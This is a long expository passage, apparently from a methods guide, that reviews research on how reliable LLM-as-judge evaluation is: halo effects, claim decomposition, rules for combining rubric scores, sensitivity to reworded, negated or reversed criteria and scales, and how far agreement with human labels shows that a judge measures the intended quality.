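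A judge that follows its instructions should therefore rank some essays differently under the two rubrics. Huynh and colleagues checked how often the rankings matched. They counted one essay as better than another on the analytic rubric only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one (Pareto dominance). For essay set 1, the tau between the two rubrics was 0.59 for the human raters and 0.76 for GPT-4o with separate calls.

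Huynh and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the judge has a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could equally be a sign of halo, since a judge that scored its general impression of an essay under every rubric would also be very consistent. Part of the gap arises simply because different people applied the two rubrics, while GPT-4o applied both. To learn more, an evaluator could correct the spelling in some essays and have them scored again. The conventions score should rise while the holistic score stays the same.

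GPT-4o agreed with people less on conventions than on any other criterion in that set (0.36, against 0.45 to 0.50). The background added for single criteria may not have suited conventions. It left out the explicit instruction to ignore spelling but kept a sentence saying that students could have corrected "these errors and omissions" given a chance to revise.

### Splitting an answer into claims

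In atomic decomposition, the judge breaks a text into its smallest separate claims and checks them one by one. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that this doesn't always improve on a holistic judgment, because small checks can make it harder to notice what an answer has left out. Whether omissions become harder to notice depends on which text the judge splits.

Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* compared four prompts in March 2026. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partially supported. One test used ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Half of its candidate answers were exact copies of the reference, and the other half covered only part of it. The table shows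 how often each judge chose the right label.

| Text that the judge splits into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Neither (holistic rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

A judge that splits the answer into claims can miss that the answer is incomplete, because every claim in it may be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way. When it split the reference instead, it had a list of everything the answer should contain, and it recognised 87%. Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) than the holistic rubric.

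The prompt for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, but that probably doesn't explain its poor results. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy was 78% whether or not the prompt mentioned completeness.

Splitting the answer did better when the errors were false claims. In a test with common misconceptions, Gemini Flash Lite was right 96.3% of the time with this method, compared with 93.0% with the holistic rubric. The judge thus tests precision when the answer is split and recall when the reference is split.

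Which method looks best therefore depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and was more lenient about omissions. One answer gave the date the US states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered the amendment's passage. The original label was "partially supported", but Zhang considered the answer supported. By the original labels, GPT-4.1 got 56 of the 60 right when it split the reference and 49 when it split the answer. By Zhang's labels, it got 51 and 54. One person's labels for 60 answers are weak evidence of what people in general would prefer, but they show that the order of the methods can reverse.

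### Three rules for the same scores

A rubric has to specify how to combine the criterion scores, even if every score is right. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove a tick. Answer A is clear and covers everything from equipment to aftercare, but it recommends smothering the tick in petroleum jelly, which doctors advise against. Answer B correctly says to grip the tick close to the skin with fine tweezers and pull straight out, but it is clumsily written and leaves out some aftercare. A judge scores both from 0 to 10.

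| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Answer B | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Three common rules give three different results.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three scores | 7.0 | 6.7 | A wins |
| Average, but accuracy below 5 limits the total to 4 | 4.0 | 6.7 | B wins |
| Every score must be at least 6 | Fails on accuracy | Fails on clarity | Both fail |

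An average is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This makes sense if a reader would accept a slightly less complete answer for a clearer one, but clear writing doesn't make bad medical advice safer. The limit in the second rule prevents that trade for serious errors and allows it otherwise. (A later section covers how to word such a limit.) The third rule doesn't let any criterion compensate for another, which suits a safety check. But it can reject too many good answers, as it did with the security reports, and it can't help a developer choose between these two answers.

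The result under the average is also fragile. Let a, c and k be the weights of accuracy, clarity and completeness, which add up to 1. B scores 6 points more than A on accuracy, 4 fewer on clarity and 3 fewer on completeness, so B's lead is

6a − 4c − 3k

With equal weights, B's lead is −1/3, so A wins. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria have 0.3 each, B's lead is +0.3, so B wins. A developer who wrote "consider accuracy, clarity and completeness" probably never chose between these weightings.

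The halo effect can make even a well-chosen rule fail. Suppose A's confident, tidy prose raises its accuracy score from 3 to 5. The limit applies only to scores below 5, so it no longer affects A, which wins by 7.7 to 6.7. A limit on inaccurate answers works only if the judge scores accuracy independently of style, which is another reason to score accuracy in a separate call.

### Conflicts that the rubric doesn't settle

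If a rubric has no rule for such conflicts, the correct verdict is that it doesn't determine a winner. In the November 2026 study that introduced silent value completion, Pan and colleagues tested whether judges recognise this. They say a rubric supports a verdict only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. In the tick example, a rubric without weights supports neither answer. A rubric that gives accuracy at least half of the total weight supports B, because B's lead is then at least 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. The developer can therefore settle this case without choosing exact weights.

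The researchers gave judges a finished comparison for each of five criteria, to separate choosing a winner from reading the answers. In one case, two answers to a simple number question were equal on correctness, format and the use of a required word. Only the first was complete, and only the second was concise. The prompt stated the Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Neither answer met this rule, and the prompt prohibited extra weights, priorities and majority voting, so the right response was "underdetermined".

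Six open-weight judges, running without reasoning, all named the right winner whenever one answer was better on some criteria and worse on none, and they recognised every tie. But in the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they often named a winner anyway.

| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.8% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 17.6% |
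| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% |

The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria. The judges were in effect taking a majority vote, which the prompt had banned. When the two answers won on the same number of criteria, no judge chose consistently, and those that named a winner always picked the answer that came first.

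Reasoning nearly eliminated this error. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and EXAONE 4.0 32B broke the rule twice in total across 9,720 judgments on similar finished comparisons. GPT-6.1-sol, given the same rule and the actual text of the answers, made no mistakes in 400 presentations of a conflict. The failures of the six open-weight judges are therefore a reason to avoid cheap judges run without reasoning, but they are not evidence about LLM judges in general.

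However, reasoning can't supply a rule that the rubric leaves out. When the researchers removed the rule and didn't say how to weigh the criteria, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 presentations, although its criterion scores showed a conflict every time. About two thirds of these verdicts were the silent value completions counted earlier. Naming a winner isn't necessarily wrong, since most people would do the same if asked which answer was better. But the developer can't know whether the judge will apply the same priority to the next pair.

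A clear rule also doesn't help if the judge's scores show no conflict where people see one. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each time, it correctly applied the rule to its own scores, which put one answer ahead on some criteria and behind on none. Halo could produce this pattern by raising the weaker scores of the answer the judge prefers overall, though the study didn't test for that.

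Criteria usually don't conflict in ordinary data. Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared answers on four criteria and chose an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so any sensible rule would choose it. That choice contradicted the person's overall preference less than 1% of the time. The researchers then restricted each criterion's weight to between 0.2 and 0.4, which settled another 756 comparisons. The rule contradicted the person's preference in 3.9% of these.

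Most verdicts in a dataset like this would therefore be the same under an average, a limit or almost any set of weights. The choice of combination rule matters only in the remaining cases, which include answers like A that are well written but contain a serious error.

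## Does the judge follow the words?

Every combination rule relies on the judge applying the criteria as written. Developers expect different verdicts when they rewrite a criterion to require something new, but not when they only tidy up its wording. An evaluator can test both expectations.

### Invariance and sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues turn their two conditions for a valid judge into numbers. If a harmless edit is one that leaves the correct verdict the same, and a meaningful edit is one that changes it, the numbers are:

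invariance = share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful edits after which the judge's verdict changes

Whether an edit should change a score depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" replaces one word and can make a claim false, while a writer can rephrase a whole paragraph without changing what it claims. Making an answer more formal shouldn't affect its score for accuracy, but it should affect its score for a friendly tone.

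An evaluator has to report invariance and sensitivity separately, because neither can be inferred from the other. A judge that passes every answer has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both judges are useless, and both average 0.5 across the two tests, as does a judge that tosses a coin.

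The same tests work for edits to the rubric. In an invented example, the criterion is "gives the return deadline as 30 days", and the answer "You have 30 days" passes.

| Text edited | Verdict should stay "pass" | Verdict should become "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "You've got 30 days." | "You have 60 days." |
| Criterion | "States that customers can return the item for 30 days" | "Gives the return deadline as 60 days" |

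Editing a criterion tests a judge's sensitivity to wording only if the edit changes the correct verdict, not just the criterion's meaning. For example, the answer "Please ask at the till" fails both the 30-day criterion and the 60-day criterion, so a judge should fail it both times.

### Edits to the answers

In their experiment on overreaching scientific claims, Chen and colleagues edited the claims and kept the criterion fixed. Their results therefore show how judges respond to a changed answer, not to a changed rubric. Three people compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which was edited, and their majority view decided whether an edit counted. This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones, which changed only formatting, register or clause order.

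The seven judges averaged 0.945 on invariance and 0.319 on sensitivity when each judge's cut-off was set to keep its invariance at 0.90 or above.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
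| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Llama 4 Scout ties for the highest invariance but has the lowest sensitivity, so it comes closest in the study to a thermometer stuck at one reading. A test of only robustness to formatting and phrasing would have ranked it joint first.

The judges did respond to the claims. On average, they changed their verdict after 31.9% of meaningful edits and 5.5% of harmless ones, a ratio of nearly six to one. A laxer cut-off would have caught more meaningful edits but also produced more false alarms.

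The invariance figure probably makes the judges look more consistent than they are. The researchers planned two more kinds of harmless edit, padding and added description, but dropped them because the annotators couldn't agree that they were harmless. One annotator thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. Judges might have been inconsistent on these edits too. All seven judges are small or cheap models, so stronger judges may well do better. The study also covers only one construct.

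Judges catch cruder edits more easily. In *RubricRobustness*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers from two benchmarks with rubrics, HealthBench and WildBench, by negating sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Scores dropped sharply as the share of negated sentences rose, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Lowering a score by a quarter often required changing more than 35% of the sentences.

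The weak response to padding may be caused by the rubric rather than the judge. An answer that tells a patient to see a doctor still does so if it also contains a paragraph about football, so a judge that passes it on the criterion "tells the patient to see a doctor" is following the words. The score will fall only if another criterion covers relevance. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests partly to check what a rubric covers. Their result depends on both the judge and the rubric, and an evaluator would have to add a relevance criterion to find out which one caused the weak response.

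### Reversed criteria

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, offers evidence that judges ignore rubrics. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers by Gemma 7B and by Llama 3.1 8B, and had Mistral-7B rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the same answers under the original and reversed criteria. The researchers expected every verdict to flip, but only 16.8% did for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

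The full results look less alarming.

| Verdicts under the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Fail both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Pass both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Almost all the verdicts that didn't flip were double fails, and a double fail can be correct. Suppose the criterion is "recommends antibiotics" and the reversed version is "advises against antibiotics". An answer that never mentions antibiotics fails both. These criteria are contraries, meaning that both can be false but they can't both be true. If the reversed version is instead "does not recommend antibiotics", every answer meets exactly one of the two criteria, so only this kind of reversal guarantees that the correct verdict flips. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria to check that the meaning had changed, but both kinds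 of reversal change the meaning.

Passing both times, by contrast, is a mistake with either kind, and it happened with 8 of Gemma's answers and 31 of Llama's. The remaining double fails could be mostly correct judgments or mostly mistakes, so the results could come from a judge that follows reversed criteria fairly well or from one that barely uses them.

A judge might produce double fails by assessing whether an answer is good instead of whether it meets the criterion. HealthBench includes criteria that describe faults, such as failing to give accurate information, and a good answer should not meet them. The judging prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) instructs the judge to answer "false" when a good answer avoids such a fault. A judge that assessed overall quality instead would fail a poor answer whatever the criterion. Gemma 7B is an old, small model, so many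 of its answers to medical questions were probably poor. This explanation fits the double fails as well as the innocent one does.

The judge's errors in another of the study's experiments are harder to excuse. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write two answers, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended verdict on both answers in 37.7% of the 493 pairs and the opposite verdict on both in 17.8%. Overall, it passed 59.4% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it, compared with the 50% of each that random guessing would pass.

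Mistral may sometimes have failed to write the answer it was asked for, although the researchers inspected the pairs. If the answers were as requested, the judge could barely apply even ordinary, unreversed criteria. In that case, its trouble with reversed criteria is weak evidence about judges that can apply ordinary ones, and far stronger models were available by late 2026.

A fairer test would use a capable judge and plain negations. It would also use answers that people had already marked as meeting one version of the criterion, so that the correct verdict was known to flip when the criterion was negated.

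### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

The same researchers trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion. The classifier, based on a language model for biomedical text called PubMedBERT, never saw the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy on criteria held back from training ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passes and the accuracy on fails, so a classifier that always guesses the same verdict scores 0.5. (Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. For one set of answers, always guessing the more common verdict was right 89.4% of the time.)

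Differences in difficulty between criteria could produce this result even if the judge doesn't decide before reading the answer. "Mentions drinking water" is an easy criterion to meet, and "gives the correct starting dose and explains when to raise it" is a hard one. A perfect judge would fail more answers on the second, and a classifier could learn to predict that from the text. The researchers acknowledge this problem and ran the reversal experiments partly to rule it out, but those experiments have problems of their own, so difficulty remains a plausible explanation.

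Some details of the classifier study fit both readings. Criteria that answers failed tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail" more often. The judge could be reacting to the negative wording, but longer criteria also usually contain more requirements, which gives an answer more ways to fail. Training the same classifier on correct human verdicts would help separate these explanations. If the text of a criterion predicted those verdicts equally well, the link between wording and verdicts would not come from the judge.

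In a security experiment, Asgari and colleagues raised the pass rate of correct reports from 2% to 100% by changing the rubric. They cite the classifier as support for their view that the rubric sets the standard. If a rubric's requirements decide which reports pass, someone who knows the requirements should be able to predict the verdicts. Anyone who knew that the reports in the experiment never offered remedies could have predicted that they would fail a check for remedies.

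The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. The security experiment used capable judges, new requirements and known correct verdicts. The reversal study used a 7-billion-parameter judge and inverted requirements, and it was often impossible to tell whether the correct verdict had changed. A capable judge clearly responds when a criterion adds a new requirement. The studies of reversed scales and negated criteria come closer to showing how well it handles an inverted one.

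### Reversed scales

In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, published in November, the researchers left the criteria alone and turned the numbers round, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 5 under one rubric and a 1 under the other. To compare the two, the researchers converted the reversed scores back:

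restored score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed score of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4.

Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so the researchers ran the ordinary rubric twice and used the repeat as a baseline:

deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and a restored reversed run

Agreement here means the share of answers that get exactly the same score. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time with the ordinary rubric but matched it only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. Its deficit is

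0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169

so reversing the scale changed about 17 more scores in every hundred than a simple repeat did.

| Judge, on SummEval | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

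The baseline makes a large difference. Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust in the middle column of scores, but GPT-5.4 is less repeatable to begin with, so reversal accounts for much less of its disagreement. (Its deficit comes from unrounded figures.)

The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks and found a deficit above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, where the deficit was exactly zero. Some of the 34 deficits are too small to mean much, but 25 exceeded 0.02, the smallest difference the researchers considered of practical interest, and had 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero.

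Kim and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar scale might simply make a judge more erratic by also running the reversed rubric twice with GPT-4o mini on a subset of SummEval. The judge was nearly as consistent with the reversed scale as with the ordinary one, but it gave different scores. The two reversed runs agreed 86.6% of the time and the two ordinary runs 90.2%, while an ordinary and a reversed run agreed only 65.0% of the time.

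Exact agreement doesn't show how far apart two scores are. A judge whose score moves from 4 to 3 counts the same as one that reads the reversed scale the wrong way round and rates an excellent summary as terrible. For Gemma on SummEval, the ranking of the summarising systems hardly depended on the direction of the scale (a rank correlation of 0.963). For GPT-4o mini on BiGGen Bench, the correlation was only 0.286, so the ranking of the models depended heavily on the scale's direction. The study also has no human comparison, and people used to giving five stars to things they like might make mistakes too when one star means excellent.

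The size of the deficit seemed to depend on the type of criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the source text. Their largest deficits were on coherence or relevance, which require more judgment. This fits the earlier evidence that a reference text steadies a judge, but Kim and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis, and safety criteria on BiGGen Bench didn't follow the pattern.

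Kim and colleagues suggest scoring every answer in both directions and averaging the results. On SummEval and BiGGen Bench, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs removes some noise. When the researchers compared one run in each direction with two ordinary runs and with two reversed runs, in 20 settings, the mixed pair never clearly beat both. Averaging the two directions makes the result independent of the scale's direction, but not necessarily more accurate. For most developers, it makes more sense to keep the scale in its usual direction and use the second run for something else.

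### Paraphrase, negation and tone

Rewording a rubric is much more common than reversing its scale by accident. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of each of several judging prompts. In one version, the question was "Is the response understandable?" and in another it was whether the response was clear and easy to comprehend. The judges were GPT-4o, Kimi-K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-VL 30B and gpt-oss-120B.

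The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated the same prompt but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people who scored answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80.

The wordings may not have been quite equivalent, since annotators gave pairs of prompts an average of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. But people applying those prompts still agreed far better than the judges did. Kappa also varied by task, at 0.69 for whether an answer followed from its evidence and 0.28 for the overall quality of open-ended answers. The judges were mostly older or mid-sized models. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* reports smaller shifts when a program first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification.

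Negation is a harder test than paraphrase. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each once as a positive requirement and once as a negative sentence with the same meaning. They also wrote each criterion once with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and once with the equivalent exception. Six low-cost judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied the criteria in Korean and English in October 2026. The paired versions mean the same thing, so a judge that gives them different verdicts must be wrong at least once, even if the correct verdict is unknown.

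The judges' verdicts differed between the positive and negative versions in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English ones. The rates for conditions and exceptions were similar. In one case, a counsellor had ended the conversation with a summary, as the criterion required. The negative version, in translation, was "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing." Claude Haiku 4.5 marked this version as violated. Its explanation correctly stated that the counsellor had summarised, but its verdict applied the rule backwards. A developer who checked only whether the explanation matched the conversation would have missed the error.

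This may also explain the poor results with reversed HealthBench criteria, since the usual way to reverse a sentence is to add a "not".

Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the short test conversations, changing its verdict between positive and negative versions in 3.5% of cases with Korean rubrics and never with English ones. Han and Kim don't credit this to the model alone, because Opus ran with reasoning switched on, while the other judges had it off or at the lowest setting. A Claude model also wrote all the criteria and conversations, without human review, which may have favoured Claude judges. Some of the other judges' changes are ordinary noise, especially for GPT-5.4 nano, which was the least consistent when given the same request again. Still, a developer can easily avoid the problem by writing "summarises the conversation in the final turn" from the start.

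The rubric's tone may also affect scores. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o score ten Advanced Placement US history essays that experts had already marked. The judges used the official rubric, an encouraging version and a fault-finding version. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average score was 0.2 points above the human average with the encouraging version and 1.2 points below it with the fault-finding version. Scores under the official wording matched the human scores exactly about 74% of the time, more often than under either alternative. Gemini was also much harsher than GPT-4o under the fault-finding rubric, marking down middling essays about four times as often.

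A drop of 1.2 points is large, but ten essays is a very small sample, and it isn't clear that the three rubrics set the same standard. Pol and Xie checked this with SBERT, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how close these are. Such programs can give high similarity scores to sentences that differ in one crucial word. Subasic and colleagues found that the SBERT similarity of two judging prompts, which averaged 0.93, barely predicted whether judges would agree under both. For example, two invented instructions, "award the point if the essay has a defensible thesis" and "withhold the point if the thesis is vague or incomplete", share a topic and most of their purpose. But a thesis can be defensible and a little vague, so a judge that scores lower under the second may be following the words exactly.

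### Reworded safety policies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both tests on the rubric itself in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* and had people check that the rewordings were equivalent. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each was safe under a written policy.

For the invariance test, a model rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, swapping in synonyms ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewording with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and how much risk the policy allowed. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of the six had changed. The researchers then subtracted the rate at which each judge changed its verdict when rerun on the same prompt.

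The sensitivity test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict policy used phrases like "any violation", while the lenient one used phrases like "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Changes on a plain rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
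| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed with the lenient policy, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should if the judges were reading it. The equivalent rewordings had much smaller effects. Moving the exceptions did the most harm for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, where it added 6.4 and 9.1 percentage points. The largest single effect was 10.4 points, for Gemini after a change of sentence structure. (Gemini's figures leave out many replies that the researchers' program couldn't read. Counting each of those as a changed verdict would raise its average from 7.6% to 26.6%.)

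In tests by Weng and colleagues, Claude Haiku changed its verdict about nine times as often for the lenient policy as for an equivalent rewording, and Gemini nearly five times as often. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. The cosmetic effects are still a fault. In one record, an agent rightly refused a clearly illegal request, and a judge called this unsafe on every rerun. The verdict became "safe" when an exception irrelevant to the case was moved to the front of the policy.

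A shift in the right direction also doesn't prove that a judge changed the right verdicts. The researchers built their main sample so that half the records had different human labels under a strict and a lenient standard. If the records in this test kept the same balance, about half the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek's rate of 70.5% would then be too high, and the rates for Claude Haiku and Gemini too low. Comparing each changed verdict with the human labels would show whether the judge was right to change it.

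GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study, passed both tests. Equivalent rewordings changed its verdicts no more than reruns did, and the lenient policy moved them only towards "safe". The researchers still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changes occurred on clear-cut records after an equivalent rewording. Since it changes 6.3% of its verdicts when rerun with the same wording, many of those changes are probably noise.

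A judge that does well under one policy may not do well under another. Among the four cheaper judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by equivalent rewordings of the main policy, but the most affected when the test was repeated on a policy with a different structure. Developers therefore need to run the tests on the rubric their judge will use.

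## What agreement with people does and does not show

Editing answers and rewording criteria can show how a judge's verdicts change, but not whether the original verdicts were right. To check that, developers usually have people label a few hundred answers, have the judge score the same answers, and report how often the judge agrees with the people.

### The argument, premise by premise

The usual argument has three premises.

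1. People can judge the quality in question, and their labels record it.
2. The judge's verdicts agree with those labels.
3. The judge could not agree so well unless it measured the same quality.

If all three conditions hold, the judge measures the quality. Developers tend to report only the agreement, because it is the one expressed as a number.

Two judges can agree with people equally often while measuring different things. In an invented example, people label 200 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Of these, 170 are either accurate and well written or inaccurate and badly written, 15 are accurate but clumsy, and 15 are polished but wrong. A judge that scores only the writing agrees with the accuracy labels on the first 170 answers and on none of the other 30, so its agreement is 85%. A judge that checks the facts but makes a random mistake on 15% of answers also reaches about 85%. However,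 the writing judge passes all 15 polished wrong answers, while the fact-checking judge passes two or three.

### When labels record a different quality

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset of chatbot replies that people rated on several qualities, including correctness and verbosity, each on a five-level scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a correlation of 0.94 between the correctness and overall helpfulness ratings for 90 of these replies. Helpfulness therefore accounts for about 88% (0.94 squared) of the variation in the correctness ratings, which are supposed to measure factual accuracy.

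In September 2026, four judges scored the same replies. Three were LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and the fourth was Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns probabilities instead of text. The study used quadratic-weighted kappa to measure the judges' agreement with the labels. This statistic corrects for chance and counts a miss by two levels four times as heavily as a miss by one. Agreement was between 0.16 and 0.30 on the correctness criterion, which asked for all the relevant facts and no errors, and between 0.58 and 0.69 on verbosity.

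This doesn't prove that the raters ignored the facts, because correct replies are more helpful, and a judge can see how long a reply is more easily than it can check a date. But the result from a fifth model hints that they may have. Perplexity trained its Decider, another model of Jev's kind, on data that included HelpSteer2's ratings, and its agreement on correctness was 0.49 with the same criterion text. It may have learned the raters' habits instead of becoming better at checking facts. Telling which would require an independent check of the facts in the 90 replies, which nobody has done. A developer who tunes a judge to match these labels may therefore be building a judge that measures helpfulness under the name "correctness".

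Sometimes LLM judges follow the criterion more closely than people do. One dialogue dataset in the study asked whether a reply makes good use of a given fact. For 18 replies, the only fact given was a placeholder meaning "no fact". The human label was a pass for all 18, but each of the three LLM judges failed 12 or 13. The raters may have reasoned that a reply shouldn't fail for not using a fact that doesn't exist. That is sensible, but the criterion doesn't say it, and an agreement score counts the judges' literal reading as a mistake.

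Asking more judges about such cases adds much less evidence than it would if the judges erred independently. In all seven of the study's datasets with graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with people (0.66 against 0.31 on HelpSteer2, averaged over its criteria). On the 84 verdicts where Jev was most confident and still differed from the human label, the LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced 50.3%. The shared answer could be a mistake, or it could be the right reading of a criterion that the human raters had applied in their own way.

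### How much agreement surface features can produce

Even when the labels are good, a judge may match them by using something that happens to accompany the quality being measured, as the writing judge did.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues measured how well such cues predict the preferred answer in datasets that developers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short runs of characters and the number of hedging words. Each predictor had to guess which of two answers to the same question the dataset marked as better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

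| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Labels that surface features reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | The way the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | The way the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | The way the pairs were built | 54.7% |

The paper gives the range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but it covers only four of them. The fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single replies instead of comparing two, and surface features recovered very little there (0.068, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The highest figure, for MT-Bench, is the only one about people's votes on pairs of answers.

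RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a cue. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers tried to keep the preferred answers from being longer, so that judges couldn't score well by favouring length. In the published dataset the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so the rule "pick the shorter one" finds the preferred answer 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench came closest to chance. Its designers wrote each pair in three styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

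There are reasons to interpret the 67.4% cautiously. A surface feature can predict a vote because it accompanies something people rightly value. For example, a longer answer may be more complete, and a list may be easier to follow. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate this from a plain preference for length. The predictors also had some information about content, because short runs of characters partly reveal the words they come from. The patterns they learned were mostly specific to each dataset. In the two cases where a predictor trained on one dataset could be tested on another, its agreement beyond chance fell to 0.157 and 0.109.

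The result does change what counts as good agreement. Chen and colleagues propose a quantity called validation power:

validation power = agreement between people − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

Validation power is the agreement among people minus the agreement between their labels and a program that uses only surface features, with both corrected for chance. On MT-Bench, the program's agreement is 0.348. If people agreed with one another at 0.60 (an invented number), validation power would be 0.252, and a judge with an agreement of 0.40 would be only 0.052 above the program. When validation power is close to zero, agreement with the labels can't distinguish a good judge from a formatting detector.

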